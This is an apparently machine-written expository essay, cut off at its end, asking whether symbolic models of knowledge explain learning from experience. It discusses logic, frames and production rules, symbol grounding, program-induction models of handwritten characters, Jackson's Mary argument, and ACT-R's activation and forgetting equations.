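# Can symbolic models of knowledge explain how people learn from experience?

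## What a symbolic model of knowledge is, and what learning from experience requires of it

A symbolic model of knowledge describes what a person knows as a collection of explicit structures, such as sentences, rules, networks of facts or small programs, and describes thinking as a series of operations on them. These structures are built from symbols, which are discrete tokens that stand for something and combine by rules that depend only on their form. Researchers in artificial intelligence and psychology began to build such models on computers in the 1950s. Two founders of the field, Newell and Simon (1975), reported in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* that symbolic models by then dominated research on problem solving, concept learning and long-term memory.

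A symbolic model may describe a person's current knowledge quite well without specifying how new experience will change it. For example, a woman who has eaten in many restaurants knows that customers pay after the meal. This expectation is common. In *Scripts in Memory for Text*, Bower, Black and Turner (1979) asked 33 Stanford undergraduates to list what people do at a fancy restaurant. Of the 730 actions on their lists, only four were mentioned by just one student, and paying the bill, after eating, was among the actions listed most often. One evening the woman goes to a restaurant that takes payment first, as Legal Seafood in Boston did in an example the AI researcher Roger Schank used in 1980. She has learned something by the end of the evening, and a symbolic model has to specify which structures changed and how.

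### One piece of knowledge in five forms

In the notation of formal logic, the diner's old expectation is a sentence:

∀v (RestaurantVisit(v) → Before(eating(v), paying(v)))

In words, for every v, if v is a visit to a restaurant, then the eating in v comes before the paying in v. Logic makes inference easy. From this sentence and the fact that tonight's outing is a restaurant visit, a mechanical rule yields the conclusion that she will pay after eating tonight. The same rule works on any sentences of that form, whatever their subject. But "every" allows no exceptions, so observing the pay-first restaurant contradicts the original sentence, and in standard logic any statement follows from a contradiction. Newell (1981), in *The Knowledge Level*, gave this as one reason for treating logic as one representation among many.

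A semantic network holds the same content as labelled links between nodes:

- restaurant visit → *has part* → eating
- restaurant visit → *has part* → paying
- eating → *comes before* → paying
- seafood restaurant visit → *is a kind of* → restaurant visit

A program can answer questions by following the links, which makes it easy to find related facts and to apply a property of a general kind to a specific one. "Not", "or" and "every" are awkward to express with links, since a plain link does not show whether the relation holds always or only usually.

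A frame gathers what someone knows about a type of situation into one record with named slots. Many slots carry a default, a value to assume until there is evidence against it:

```
RESTAURANT VISIT
  customer:         a person
  server:           a person, suitably dressed
  food:             whatever the customer orders
  time of payment:  after the meal (default)
```

Frames make it easy to fill in details that nobody mentioned. In an example from Bower and colleagues, John goes to a restaurant, orders lasagna, and later pays and leaves. Any reader can tell that he ate the lasagna. Schank and the psychologist Robert Abelson called a frame for a routine sequence of actions a script. Frames also handle exceptions easily. The pay-first visit gets its own record, with "before the meal" in the payment slot, and the default stays the same. But because exceptions never change the default, nothing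 in the frame indicates when the default should change.

A production rule is an if-then rule that acts when its conditions match the current contents of working memory, the few facts that a person has in mind at the moment:

```
IF    I am in a restaurant, and I have finished eating,
      and I have not paid
THEN  ask for the bill
```

This form suits action because it produces the right step at the right moment without a search through stored facts. It is much less useful for answering a tourist who asks when restaurants take payment. It also fails at the pay-first restaurant, without signaling an error. The diner has already paid by the time she finishes eating, so the rule's conditions don't match and it never applies, and some other part of the model has to detect the surprise.

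Finally, the knowledge can be a short program:

```
visit(restaurant):
    enter, sit down, order
    eat
    pay
    leave
```

Programs can easily represent sequence and variation. Moving one line gives the version in which the customer pays first, and adding a parameter lets a single program cover both kinds of restaurant. But many different programs produce the same visit, so we can't tell which one a person has by watching her eat out.

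The five forms overlap heavily in content but differ in how much work it takes to use that content. Newell summarized this as "Representation = Knowledge + Access". One of his examples asks whether dominoes that each cover two squares can cover the 62 squares of a chessboard with two opposite corners missing. If the problem is represented as ways of laying down dominoes, there are far too many arrangements to search. Counting colours quickly shows that the covering is impossible, because opposite corners share a colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, and every domino must cover one of each. At the time, nobody had found a way to state the search for a good representation so that a program could attempt it. A theory of learning faces the same problem, since experience may improve the form of what someone knows as well as add to it.

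### Three hypotheses about symbols and minds

Newell and Simon turned the practice of building such models into a general claim. They define a physical symbol system as a machine that holds symbols as physical patterns, joins them into larger expressions, and runs processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions. An expression designates an object if, given the expression, the system can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on it. How symbols become connected to the world is a further question, known as the grounding problem. The physical symbol system hypothesis is that such a system has the "necessary and sufficient means" for general intelligent action. The means are sufficient in that any large enough physical symbol system could, with the right organisation, show intelligence of human scope, and necessary in that anything with such intelligence will prove on analysis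 to be a physical symbol system.

They presented this as an empirical generalisation, open to refutation. Their evidence for sufficiency was two decades of programs that played chess, solved puzzles or interpreted scenes. Their evidence for necessity came from programs that modelled human behaviour, such as the General Problem Solver, many of whose mechanisms were drawn from transcripts of people thinking aloud. They also argued that no rival theory was specific enough to compete, since neither behaviourism nor Gestalt psychology had shown that its mechanisms could produce intelligent behaviour on complex tasks. The case for necessity was weaker, because a symbolic program can match a person well on some tasks even if the person uses a different mechanism, and the spread of neural networks in the 1980s provided a specific rival.

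The hypothesis leaves room for a theory of learning. By definition, a physical symbol system has processes that can modify any expression in arbitrary ways, so it can record whatever the diner learns. But the definition does not determine which of the many possible modifications one prepaid meal should cause.

Newell later argued that knowledge belongs to a separate level of description, above the level of symbols. At this knowledge level, an observer attributes goals, possible actions and knowledge to an agent, and predicts its behaviour from a single law, the principle of rationality, under which an agent selects an action if it knows the action will lead to one of its goals. On this view, knowledge is whatever the observer must attribute to the agent for these predictions to work. Newell based his argument on existing practice. AI researchers already explained a chess program's failure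 to avoid a draw by saying that it didn't know about repeated positions, and ordinary people predict one another in the same way ("Sure, he'll fix it. He knows about cars") without knowing what processing goes on inside.

He also called the level radically incomplete. It works for predicting that a man can find his own bedroom, but works badly for predicting whether he still remembers a telephone number he has just looked up. This gap is serious for learning, because an agent at the knowledge level keeps everything it has ever known and knows everything that follows from it. At this level, the diner's evening can therefore only add to her knowledge. If she forgets the restaurant's name, or orders more quickly on her fifth visit, what changes is her access to that knowledge, which only a description at the level of symbols can capture. In a footnote, Newell remarked that learning, like representation,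 had a "magical quality" in the field, and left it for "a different time".

The language of thought hypothesis holds that thinking uses inner symbols that combine as words do in sentences, so that the meaning of a thought depends on its parts and their arrangement. On this view, to believe that customers pay after eating is to stand in a certain relation to an inner sentence with that meaning. Jerry Fodor revived the idea in 1975 with an argument from scientific practice, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* reconstructs. The best available theories of perception, decision-making and language comprehension explained these abilities as computation over inner symbols, so anyone who accepted the theories had reason to accept the symbols. A second argument, from productivity, was that people can think indefinitely many new thoughts with a finite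 stock of concepts, and rules for combining symbols explain how. Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn later added an argument from the systematic relations among thoughts. Fodor also held that mental operations respond only to the form of the symbols. With well-chosen rules, such operations lead from true sentences to other true sentences, so a purely physical device could reason sensibly.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected to the hypothesis with the example of a chess program. A rival programmer had told him that it "thinks it should get its queen out early", which predicted the program's play well, yet no such statement appeared in its code. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fodor answered that the hypothesis requires explicit symbols for what a thinker consults, while the rules that govern the symbols may be built into the machinery. The answer is fair, but it means that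 reliable behaviour is poor evidence of explicit knowledge, since a diner who always waits for the bill may have no inner sentence about bills.

Defenders of the language of thought hypothesis now claim less than Fodor did. Porot and Mandelbaum (2025), in *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, describe it as a "working hypothesis" that competes with others, and many of its supporters accept that people also think with images and maps. *The best game in town* (Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum, 2022) lists six properties that a language of thought typically has, so that experiments can look for each. Lupyan (2023), in *Is language-of-thought the best game in the town we live?*, argues that predictions based on three of these properties fit actual human thinking poorly: discrete parts, symbols that keep their identity whatever role they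 play in a thought, and logical operators such as "not".

### The problem and the steps

Part of this dispute is about what kind of description a symbolic model gives. In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished several levels of description. Two of them are the computational level, which specifies what problem a system solves and why, and the algorithmic level, which specifies the representations and steps it uses. *From Symbols to Knowledge Systems* (Augusto, 2021) describes a Turing machine, an idealised computer, that adds two and three. The machine starts with the strokes 11 and 111 with a gap between them. It writes a stroke in the gap, runs to the end of the row, erases one stroke and stops at 11111. Most adults remember that the answer is five, so they solve the same problem as the machine at the computational level but share none of its steps at the algorithmic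 level. A theory that people add by erasing strokes would predict every sum correctly but misdescribe how people reach the answer.

Kintsch and Mannes (1987), in *Generating Scripts From Memory*, proposed that when people list the events of a routine activity in order, such as eating at a restaurant, they assemble the list by ordinary retrieval from a store of knowledge that contains no ready-made scripts. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude from an ordered list alone that students are reading off a stored script. One commentary, *Language-of-thought hypothesis* (2023), similarly holds that inner sentences can be a useful abstraction over processes that do not fully have the required structure. A modeller who accepts that view still has a theory of what people learn, but no longer claims to describe how they learn it.

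### What changes when someone learns

"Acquiring new experience" covers several changes, and the diner may go through all of them. She has to perceive the event and encode it, interpreting a cashier's outstretched hand as "they want the money now". She stores the episode, and another pay-first restaurant may later remind her of it. With repeated visits she gets faster and stops hesitating at the counter, although she may have learned no new fact since the first evening. She generalises, perhaps to all seafood restaurants or to every place with a till by the door, but she cannot tell from one visit which is right. She may form a new concept, "prepaid restaurant" (Fodor doubted that anyone could learn a truly new basic concept). She also has to revise her beliefs, and can drop the old rule, weaken it to "usually", or decide that the place was not a proper restaurant.

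Any one of these changes can easily happen without the others. She can remember the evening in detail and still expect the bill at the end everywhere else. Each of the five forms also suits some changes better than others. Production rules are well suited to representing the effects of practice, and logical sentences make explicit the conflict that calls for revision, whereas a frame can accommodate the odd evening without any revision. Success with one kind of change is therefore weak evidence that the same model will account for the others.

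"Experience" can also mean what the evening felt like, including the smell of frying fish or the small embarrassment at the till. Philosophers disagree over whether any arrangement of symbols could account for how an experience feels. Whichever side is right, a model of learning only has to explain how the evening changed the diner's memory, expectations and behaviour.

### What a model has to match

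A model that ends up with the fact that some restaurants take payment first has passed only the easiest test, because a programmer could have typed the fact in. To capture human learning, a model should also make the mistakes people make, learn at a similar pace, and respond as people do to the order of events.

Mistakes in memory can be especially informative. In an experiment by Bower and colleagues, 45 students read 18 short stories about routine activities. About half an hour later, they rated how sure they were that they had read certain sentences, on a scale from 1 to 7. When students had read only one story of a given type, sentences from the story averaged 5.46 and false ones 1.71. Sentences describing actions that belonged to the routine but were not in the story averaged 3.91, so the students partly remembered things they had never read. The average for these unstated actions rose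 to 4.62 when students had read two stories of the same type, such as one about a doctor and one about a dentist, and to 4.81 when they had read three.

Bower and colleagues compared two symbolic models of this result. In one, the reader makes a complete copy of the script for each story and fills the gaps with defaults. In the other, the reader stores only the sentences of the story and leaves traces of activation on a general script that all such stories share. Both models can answer questions about what must have happened, and both produce some false memories. Both can also accommodate slower answers about unstated events, so response times don't distinguish them. Only the shared script explains why a story about a visit to the dentist contaminates the memory of one about a visit to the doctor, because separate copies have no natural way to interfere. The fit was still imperfect, since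 in a companion experiment on recall the contamination stopped growing after the second story, and Bower and colleagues had no explanation for this.

Students who read the events of a routine in scrambled order tended to recall them in the usual order, and a model of memory should do the same. A model of learning also has to show whether the order of experiences affects what the learner ends up knowing. Someone whose first three restaurants all took payment in advance may form a different rule from someone who visited those three after a hundred ordinary ones, even if both end up with the same total experience.

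Speed of learning means how much experience a change takes. If the diner has her purse ready on her second visit, a model that needs a thousand prepaid meals to learn the same thing is wrong about her, even if it eventually becomes accurate. A model that rewrites its general rule after every odd evening learns too quickly. The time people take within a single task is also evidence. Bower and colleagues found that people read a sentence faster when it came one step after the previous sentence in the underlying script than when it came two or three steps after, so a model can be tested on the script's internal structure as well as its contents. They also found that people remembered deviations that affected a character's goals better than the routine actions around them. If early payment counts as such a deviation, a good model of the diner should retain it even after details such as the menu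 and the table are lost.

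## How perception is turned into symbols

Every version of the diner's knowledge contains some symbol for paying, but none specifies how she recognizes a payment. When the cashier holds out a hand, light from it reaches the diner's eyes. Her working memory must soon contain something like "they want the money now" so that a rule can match it or a sentence can contradict it. A programmer who types that line into a model has skipped the step of turning what the diner sees into symbols.

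### Harnad's dictionary

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asked how the symbols in a purely symbolic model could have a meaning that does not come from the people who interpret them. His example is a person trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where every definition leads only to more Chinese characters. If Chinese is her second language, she might still learn it, as cryptologists can decipher ancient scripts, because she can draw on her first language and her knowledge of the world. Harnad thought the task impossible for someone with no first language, and a purely symbolic model is in that position.

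Harnad and several co-authors later formalized the point in *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008), which treats a dictionary as a network of words linked by their definitions. Definitions are circular, so nobody can learn the whole dictionary from definitions alone. But a reader who already knows a certain smaller set of words can learn all the rest from their definitions. The meanings of that smaller set must come from outside the dictionary, and for people they could come from sensory and motor experience or be innate.

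The worry comes from the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following rules about the shapes of the characters. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) reads Searle as asking for an explanation of how a whole system could understand Chinese when the part that manipulates the symbols does not. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that Searle meant his argument to cover neural networks too, whereas Harnad aimed his only at symbolic models, which he hoped to repair.

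Defenders of symbolic models usually answered that the symbols get their meaning once someone connects the system to the world in the right way, for example through a camera. Harnad replied that picking out the right objects is most of the problem of cognition, so a camera hardly begins to solve it. His own proposal builds up from the senses:

- An *iconic representation* is an analog copy of what reaches the senses, such as the shape a horse casts on the retina. By comparing two such copies, a person can tell whether two horses look alike.
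- A *categorical representation* keeps only the features that reliably separate horses from the things people might confuse with them, such as mules. This makes it possible to identify a horse. A neural network could learn these features from many copies, with feedback on the right name for each.
- A *symbolic representation* combines the names of categories. Harnad's example is "zebra" = "horse" & "stripes". Someone who has learned to identify horses and stripes could then recognise a zebra at first sight.

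"Zebra" gets its connection to the world from "horse" and "stripes", much as the rest of the dictionary depends on the words the reader already knew. Harnad's scheme was a sketch rather than a working program, and it suits objects such as horses better than activities such as paying in a restaurant. Handing over coins, tapping a card and signing a room bill look nothing alike, so "paying" cannot get its meaning from a shared visual feature. The scheme would have to build it from other grounded words, and nobody had shown how many steps that takes or whether the same method could produce logical words such as "not".

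Harnad proposed two tests of success. The tokens must form a proper symbol system, and the model must be able to discriminate, identify and describe the things its symbols refer to. He conceded that a model could pass both and still lack subjective meaning. Alberts (2020), in *Not cheating on the Turing Test*, likewise distinguishes a stronger reading of the grounding problem from a weaker one, and argues that AI researchers should pursue the weaker one by tying as much language use as possible to what a robot perceives and does.

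### Thinking with stored perceptions

On Harnad's account, people recognise things using sensory representations and reason using arbitrary tokens. Barsalou (1999) argued in *Perceptual symbol systems* that the tokens are redundant. If the token for a dog has meaning only because it calls up stored perceptions of dogs, a mind could reason with those perceptions directly.

Suppose the diner watches the cashier. This produces a pattern of activity in her sensory and motor areas. She attends to part of it, such as the part for the open palm, and stores that part in memory. Memories of other open palms collect around it and form what Barsalou calls a simulator, which can re-create the perception in many variations when no palm is in view. She thinks about a future payment by running several simulators together. When she judges that this hand is asking for money, she attaches a simulator to the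 hand in front of her, and this judgment can be true or false, like a sentence. Simulators for abstract concepts also draw on inner events, such as comparing two things or feeling hungry. Perceptual symbols are symbols in a looser sense than Newell and Simon's, because they resemble the perceptions they came from and the resemblance affects what the mind can do with them.

Barsalou argued against arbitrary tokens partly because nobody had direct evidence of them, or of any process in the brain that converts perceptions into them. He also pointed out that injury to the visual system disrupts people's knowledge of categories they know mainly by sight, such as birds. This is a problem for a theory in which knowledge is independent of the senses, but Harnad's model predicts it too, since the same injury would cut "bird" off from whatever grounds it. Barsalou's objection that theories of arbitrary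 tokens predict too little is harder to answer. When people rotate an object in imagination, the angle affects their performance. A theory of stored perceptions predicts this, whereas a theory of arbitrary tokens can accommodate almost any result after the fact.

His own theory relies heavily on attention. Nothing in the scene itself determines that the open palm is worth keeping rather than the cashier's sleeve, so attention has to select it.

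### Who did the hard part?

Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992) thought that most symbolic models avoided this selection altogether, because researchers described a situation by hand and gave the description to the program. Two of their examples were BACON, which finds scientific laws in data, and the Structure-Mapping Engine (SME), which finds analogies by matching the relations in two descriptions. Chalmers and his colleagues objected that the inputs to SME and similar programs were small and had the relevant information "selected and ready for immediate use". For example, the line "the customer paid and then ate" keeps the order of two events but omits the wallpaper and the cashier's accent. Choosing which details to keep is most of the work for someone who is still trying to figure out what was odd about the evening.

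They also rejected the defence that a separate module could one day supply the descriptions, because they held that perception cannot be separated from thinking, even in principle. They favoured a model called Copycat, which solves puzzles such as "if abc changes to abd, what does aabbcc change to?" Copycat builds its description of each string while it compares the strings, so the description depends on the comparison.

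Forbus, Gentner and colleagues (1998) replied on behalf of SME in *Analogy just looks like high level perception*. They pointed out that Copycat's inputs are typed letters, not images of letters, and that its designers set by hand which concepts may stand in for one another and how easily. This is accurate, but it only shows that the two programs share a fault. Their better argument is that processes that interact can still be studied separately. Physiologists learn a great deal by studying the heart and the lungs individually, even though the two constantly depend on each other. Likewise, one process might build descriptions and another compare them, with the two taking turns.

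An experiment that Forbus and colleagues discuss fits this account. People looked at a drawing of a creature whose hand could be seen as having three or four prongs. They reported three prongs when they compared it with a three-pronged creature, and four when they compared it with a four-pronged one. Comparison clearly affected what they saw, as Chalmers and colleagues would expect. But a modular system could produce the same effect if it first recorded some bumps, then got a suggestion from the comparison and checked the drawing again. The drawing also limited what people could see, since it did not allow for six prongs.

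Forbus and colleagues also cited the program PHINEAS as proof that modules can build new descriptions. In one test, PHINEAS had no theory of heat and was given an account of the temperature changes when a hot brick is put into cold water. It retrieved a stored case in which liquid flows until two pressures are equal, used SME to match temperature with pressure, and proposed a new process, in effect heat flow. It then used background knowledge to fill gaps in the proposal and checked by simulation that the new theory explained the observations. Nobody had supplied the theory, but the account of the brick was already given in terms of temperature, and choosing those terms was a large part of the historical problem of explaining heat.

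CogSketch, a later program from the same research group, starts at an earlier stage, with digital ink. Forbus, Liang and Rabkina (2017) explain in *Representation and Computation in Cognitive Models* that it breaks the ink into edges, regroups the edges into shapes and computes the relations among them. The resulting descriptions can be fairly rich, averaging 2.5 objects and 16 relations in one set of geometric analogy problems. If a comparison goes badly, the program can redescribe the drawing and try again.

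Models built on CogSketch scored at the 75th percentile on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a standard test in which people complete a pattern of shapes. On geometric analogies of the form "A is to B as C is to what?", a model accounted for more than three quarters of the variation in people's response times. The same kinds of description were also used for a third task, finding the odd one out among six images, so the researchers weren't tailoring a description to each answer. This is a substantial reply to the charge of hand-coding, at least for line drawings. But the researchers pasted the shapes in from PowerPoint, so the program didn't have to handle shadows, clutter or overlapping objects, and they chose the set of relations themselves.

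### Reading a character as a set of pen strokes

Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2015), in *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction*, began with pixels. They collected 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 writing systems and built a model, Bayesian Program Learning, that treats each character as a short program for drawing it. Its primitives, the basic pieces from which it builds everything else, are small movements of a pen. The model assumes that characters come about in four steps:

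1. Choose how many strokes the character has and how many movements make up each stroke. A stroke lasts from when the pen touches the paper until it lifts, and brief pauses separate the movements within it.
2. Fill in each stroke with movements from a library, where each movement makes some successors more likely than others, and give each movement a size and an exact curve.
3. Decide where each stroke starts. It may start independently, or at the beginning, at the end or somewhere along an earlier stroke.
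4. Draw an example by running this program with small random variations in the movements, the starting points and the overall shape, and turn the ink into pixels.

The first three steps define a character type, ψ. The fourth produces a particular drawing, θ, and its image, I. For M drawings of one character, the model assigns the probability

P(ψ, θ₁…θ_M, I₁…I_M) = P(ψ) × ∏ₘ P(θₘ | ψ) × P(Iₘ | θₘ)

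Here P(ψ) is the prior, which measures how plausible such a character is before the model receives any image of it. The next factor measures how likely someone drawing that character is to make this particular drawing, and the last measures how likely that drawing is to produce these pixels. Lake and colleagues fitted the probabilities and the library of movements to 30 of the alphabets, using recordings of people's pen movements as well as the images. They then tested the model on images from alphabets they had not used for fitting.

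To interpret a new image, the model works backwards from the pixels to the strokes. It uses fast methods to generate possible ways to divide the ink into strokes, adjusts the most promising ones to fit the image better, and keeps a handful as programs, each with a score. When shown a second image, it refits each program to the new ink and calculates how probable the second image is given the first. A high probability means the two images probably show the same character.

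In the main test, people and programs received one example of an unfamiliar character and had to find another example of it among 20 characters from the same alphabet.

| Learner | Errors |
|---|---|
| People (40 participants) | 4.5% |
| Bayesian Program Learning | 3.3% |
| The same model with no learned knowledge of how drawings of a character vary | 11.0% |
| The same model limited to a single stroke | 14.0% |
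| Siamese network, a neural network optimised for this task | 8.0% |
| Standard deep convolutional network | 13.5% |
| Guessing | 95% |

The comparison with neural networks is now out of date. In 2017 a network called the attentive recurrent comparator, which learns to judge whether two images match, brought the error rate down to 1.5%, though with an enlarged training set. Low error at this task is therefore no longer evidence that a learner needs strokes. The comparison among versions of the model is still useful, since it shows how much of the model's success depends on dividing characters into parts. The model also depended less on prior experience than the convolutional network did. When Lake and colleagues cut the training from 30 alphabets to five, the model's error rate was still only about 4%, while the convolutional network's rose above 22%.

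A person who has seen a character once can also draw it. Lake and colleagues showed judges nine new drawings by people and nine by the model, and asked which set came from the model. The judges were right 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and only three of 48 did reliably better than chance. They were right 59% of the time when they watched films of the drawing process, and 71% when the films showed the model drawing its strokes in random order and direction. So the model had learned part of how people write as well as what their writing looks like. It could also invent characters to suit an unfamiliar alphabet, and the judges correctly identified the model's set 49% of the time.

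These results make the model a strong candidate for explaining how adults perceive characters, but similar error rates do not establish that people and the model confuse the same characters. Lake and colleagues acknowledge that the model also misses structure that people notice, such as parallel lines, symmetry and the optional bar across a 7. The model learned its library of movements from data, but its designers built in the assumptions that characters consist of strokes, that strokes consist of movements and that strokes attach to one another in certain ways. It therefore does not explain how a child who has never held a pen comes to have that framework.

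### Symbols that a network learns for itself

Baek, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Theorize the World from Observation*, built a system that learns its own symbols. The Neural Theorizer, or NEO, receives pairs of observations from before and after a change. It gets no words, no task labels and no indication of which pairs involve the same kind of change. From these pairs it learns a set of discrete, initially meaningless codes and a network that computes what each code does to an internal description of the scene. A code comes to mean "move left" if applying it has that effect. A second network takes the current description and the target, picks a code, applies it and repeats until the result is close enough to the second observation. The sequence of codes is NEO's explanation of the change.

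Training shapes the vocabulary in two ways. It can penalise long sequences, so that an extra step is worthwhile only if it improves accuracy enough to outweigh the penalty. It also requires every intermediate description to correspond to a possible observation, which prevents the system from passing through meaningless states on the way to the right answer. Without this second requirement, the system recovered almost none of the true basic operations and failed every test. The length penalty was less clearly useful. In one set of trials, the system recovered all the basic operations even when the setting favoured longer sequences, but only about a fifth of them when the penalty was too strong, because it then merged several operations into one code.

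Baek and colleagues tested NEO by having it explain one change and then apply the same explanation to a different starting point. In one domain an object moves around a 10 × 10 grid, in another a number is multiplied by some combination of 2, 3, 5 and 7, and in a third NEO receives small photographs before and after edits such as rotation or brightening. Some basic operations never occurred alone in training, so NEO had to extract them from longer combinations.

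On the grid, NEO was trained on a third of the possible short combinations. Its explanations then transferred correctly in 93% of cases with new combinations and 85% of cases with sequences longer than any in training. A competing model that represents each change with a single discrete code scored 98% on familiar combinations and zero on new ones. Another, which uses a single continuous code, could often reproduce the change it was shown, but its explanations almost never worked on a second example.

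NEO did worse on arithmetic, scoring 35% on new combinations and about 4% on longer ones. To get from 73 to 273,750, for example, it has to find six multiplications and carry them out exactly. When it sampled 1,024 candidate explanations and took the most common, the scores rose to 76% and 52%, which suggests that it had learned the multiplications but did not reliably choose the right ones. The arithmetic inputs were also whole numbers, so people had already done the conversion into symbols in that domain.

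Whether this grounds symbols or only moves them inside a network depends on what one requires of a symbol. NEO meets part of Harnad's requirement, because its code for "left" has a use that doesn't depend on a human interpreter, and a network connects the code to observations, as Harnad thought it should. But the codes stand for changes, not things, and NEO can combine them only in sequence. It cannot form "not left" or "every object moved left". It selects each code based on the current description and the target, both of which are patterns of numbers in a network, rather than by rules about the form of the earlier codes. The codes are closer to a list of moves than to sentences that the system reasons with.

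Barsalou's question about redundancy therefore applies here too. The three main models compared with NEO all explain a change in a single step, so NEO's better results are good evidence for breaking changes into reusable steps, but weaker evidence that the steps must be discrete symbols. NEO is also untested as a theory of human learning, because Baek and colleagues compared it with other programs, not with people. They note that its codes need not match human concepts or true causes, since training rewards only an accurate reconstruction of the second observation.

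### What Mary learns when she sees red

Even a fully grounded vocabulary might not capture what an experience is like. In 1982 the philosopher Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and has learned every physical fact about colour and colour vision from books and a black-and-white screen. Jackson argued that when she leaves the room and sees something red, she learns what it is like to see red. Since she already had all the physical facts, he concluded that some facts are not physical. He later gave up this conclusion, but the example is still relevant to what explicit structures can hold. Mary could have recognised a zebra from Harnad's description, because she could see horses and stripes on her screen, but no description would have shown her what red looks like.

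David Lewis, in *What Experience Teaches* (1988), replied that Mary gains abilities but no new information. She can now recognise red by sight, remember it and imagine it, much as someone who learns to ride a bicycle gains an ability that no manual could have given her. If Lewis is right, Mary's store of knowledge was not missing any sentences, so adding more would not have helped. A symbolic model could still represent part of the change, for instance as a production rule that acts when she sees red, but only if the model also includes mechanisms for detecting red and re-creating it in imagination. Most of what she learned would then be in those mechanisms, outside the explicit structures.

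Brian Loar objected that Mary can reason with what she has learned. She might think, "If red looks like this, then orange probably looks a little like this too", and an ability cannot serve as the "if" part of a thought. In *Phenomenal States* (1990), he proposed that she gains a new concept of something she already knew about under another description, as a person might know about both water and H₂O before finding out that they are the same. She acquires the concept by having the experience and applies it by recognising the experience when it recurs.

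Loar's reply gives explicit structures a larger role. Mary's new concept could be a token that combines with her old ones in beliefs such as "ripe tomatoes look like this". But she could not have built it from the tokens she had in the room, because what it stands for depends on its link to an experience of red. A programmer therefore could not give a model Mary's concept just by typing in a new token.

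## How single experiences are stored, recalled and applied to new cases

Suppose the diner has interpreted the cashier's hand correctly, and her working memory now contains "this restaurant takes payment before the meal". Once she starts reading the menu, that information will soon be displaced. For it to affect what she does next month, she has to store it, find it again among everything else she knows, and work out what it implies about a restaurant she has never visited.

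ACT-R and Soar both have detailed accounts of storage and recall. They are cognitive architectures, fixed sets of memories and processes in which researchers can build models of many different tasks. Laird (2022), in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*, finds the two similar in structure but different in purpose. Researchers use ACT-R mainly to model human behaviour and Soar mainly to build general AI agents. Perhaps for this reason, ACT-R has the better account of how memories fade, while Soar keeps a fuller record of past events.

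### What comes to mind in ACT-R

ACT-R stores each fact as a memory chunk, a small bundle of labelled values such as (restaurant: Legal Seafood; payment: before the meal). Every chunk has an activation, a number that measures how available it is at the moment. Anderson and colleagues (2004), in *An Integrated Theory of the Mind*, define the activation of chunk i as

Aᵢ = Bᵢ + Σⱼ Wⱼ Sⱼᵢ

Here Bᵢ is the base-level activation, which depends on when the person encountered the fact. The sum is the spreading activation, which depends on the present situation. Each j is a cue that the person is attending to now. Wⱼ is the share of attention that cue j gets, and Sⱼᵢ is the strength of the association between cue j and the chunk.

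The formula for base-level activation is

B = ln(Σₖ tₖ^−d)

where tₖ is the time since the kth encounter, d is the rate of decay and ln is the natural logarithm. Most ACT-R models set d to 0.5. Suppose that the diner came across the fact about Legal Seafood 1, 4 and 100 hours ago. The three encounters contribute 1, 0.5 and 0.1, which add up to 1.6, so B = ln 1.6, or about 0.47. Recent encounters count for more, but they also fade faster. Over the next day the newest contribution will drop from 1 to 0.2, and the oldest only from 0.10 to 0.09.

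Two more equations turn activation into behaviour:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(A − τ)/s))

T = F × e^(−A)

P is the probability of recalling the chunk. The threshold τ is the activation at which recall succeeds half the time, and s, usually about 0.4, measures how much activation fluctuates from moment to moment. T is the time a successful recall takes, and F converts activation into seconds. Modellers choose τ and F for each task, although Anderson and colleagues report that F tends to be close to 0.35 × e^τ, so a chunk at the threshold takes about a third of a second to recall.

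The table shows how one more encounter now would affect the diner's recall an hour from now, if τ is 0.5 and she has no cue to help her remember.

| One hour from now | No further encounter | One more encounter now |
|---|---|---|
| Hours since each encounter | 2, 5, 101 | 1, 2, 5, 101 |
| Sum of contributions | 1.25 | 2.25 |
| Base-level activation | 0.23 | 0.81 |
| Probability of recall | 34% | 69% |
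| Recall time | 0.46 s | 0.26 s |

Cues help most when they have few other associations. ACT-R divides attention equally among the cues, so with n cues each W is 1/n. It sets the strength of each association to S − ln(fan), where S is a constant and the fan is the number of facts that involve the cue. Suppose S is 2, and the diner notices that she is in a restaurant and that there is a till by the door. If she knows six facts about restaurants and two about tills by doors, the strengths are about 0.21 and 1.31. Each W is 1/2, so the chunk's activation rises by half the sum of the strengths, or about 0.76.

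This formula predicts the fan effect: people take longer to recognise a fact about something when they know more facts about it. In an experiment that Anderson and colleagues describe, people learned sentences such as "A hippie was in the park". Each person and place appeared in either one sentence or three. The participants then practised recognising the same sentences for ten days. The model gives a third of the attention to each of "hippie", "in" and "park". If the person and the place both appear in three sentences rather than one, each of their associations is weaker by ln 3, or 1.10, so activation is lower by two thirds of 1.10, or 0.73. Retrieval should take e^0.73, or about 2.1, times as long. With practice, base-level activation grows roughly as half the logarithm of the number of repetitions, so four times as much practice halves the retrieval time.

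The fan effect, measured in milliseconds, should therefore shrink with practice but never disappear, and people should eventually respond faster to a well-practised sentence with many competitors than to a new sentence with none. Both predictions held, and the correlation between predicted and observed times was 0.986. The experimenters estimated only two numbers from these data, and those numbers could not have produced the correlation because they only shift and stretch the predicted curve.

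However, the fan is a crude measure. With S at 2, a cue linked to eight or more facts would make a related chunk harder to recall than no cue at all, and any adult knows far more than eight facts about restaurants. A modeller therefore has to choose S to suit the size of the experiment. The formula also counts facts regardless of whether they fit together. People who learn that a palm, a bin and a payphone are all in the hotel can picture one lobby, and they show less interference than people who learn that the hotel, the library and the airport each have a payphone.

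### Why memories fade as they do

The base-level equation came from an argument about what memory is for. Anderson and Schooler (1991), in *Reflections of the Environment in Memory*, reasoned that a system with very many memories can't keep all of them ready, so it should favour those it is most likely to need. If so, memories should fade at the rate that old information stops being useful.

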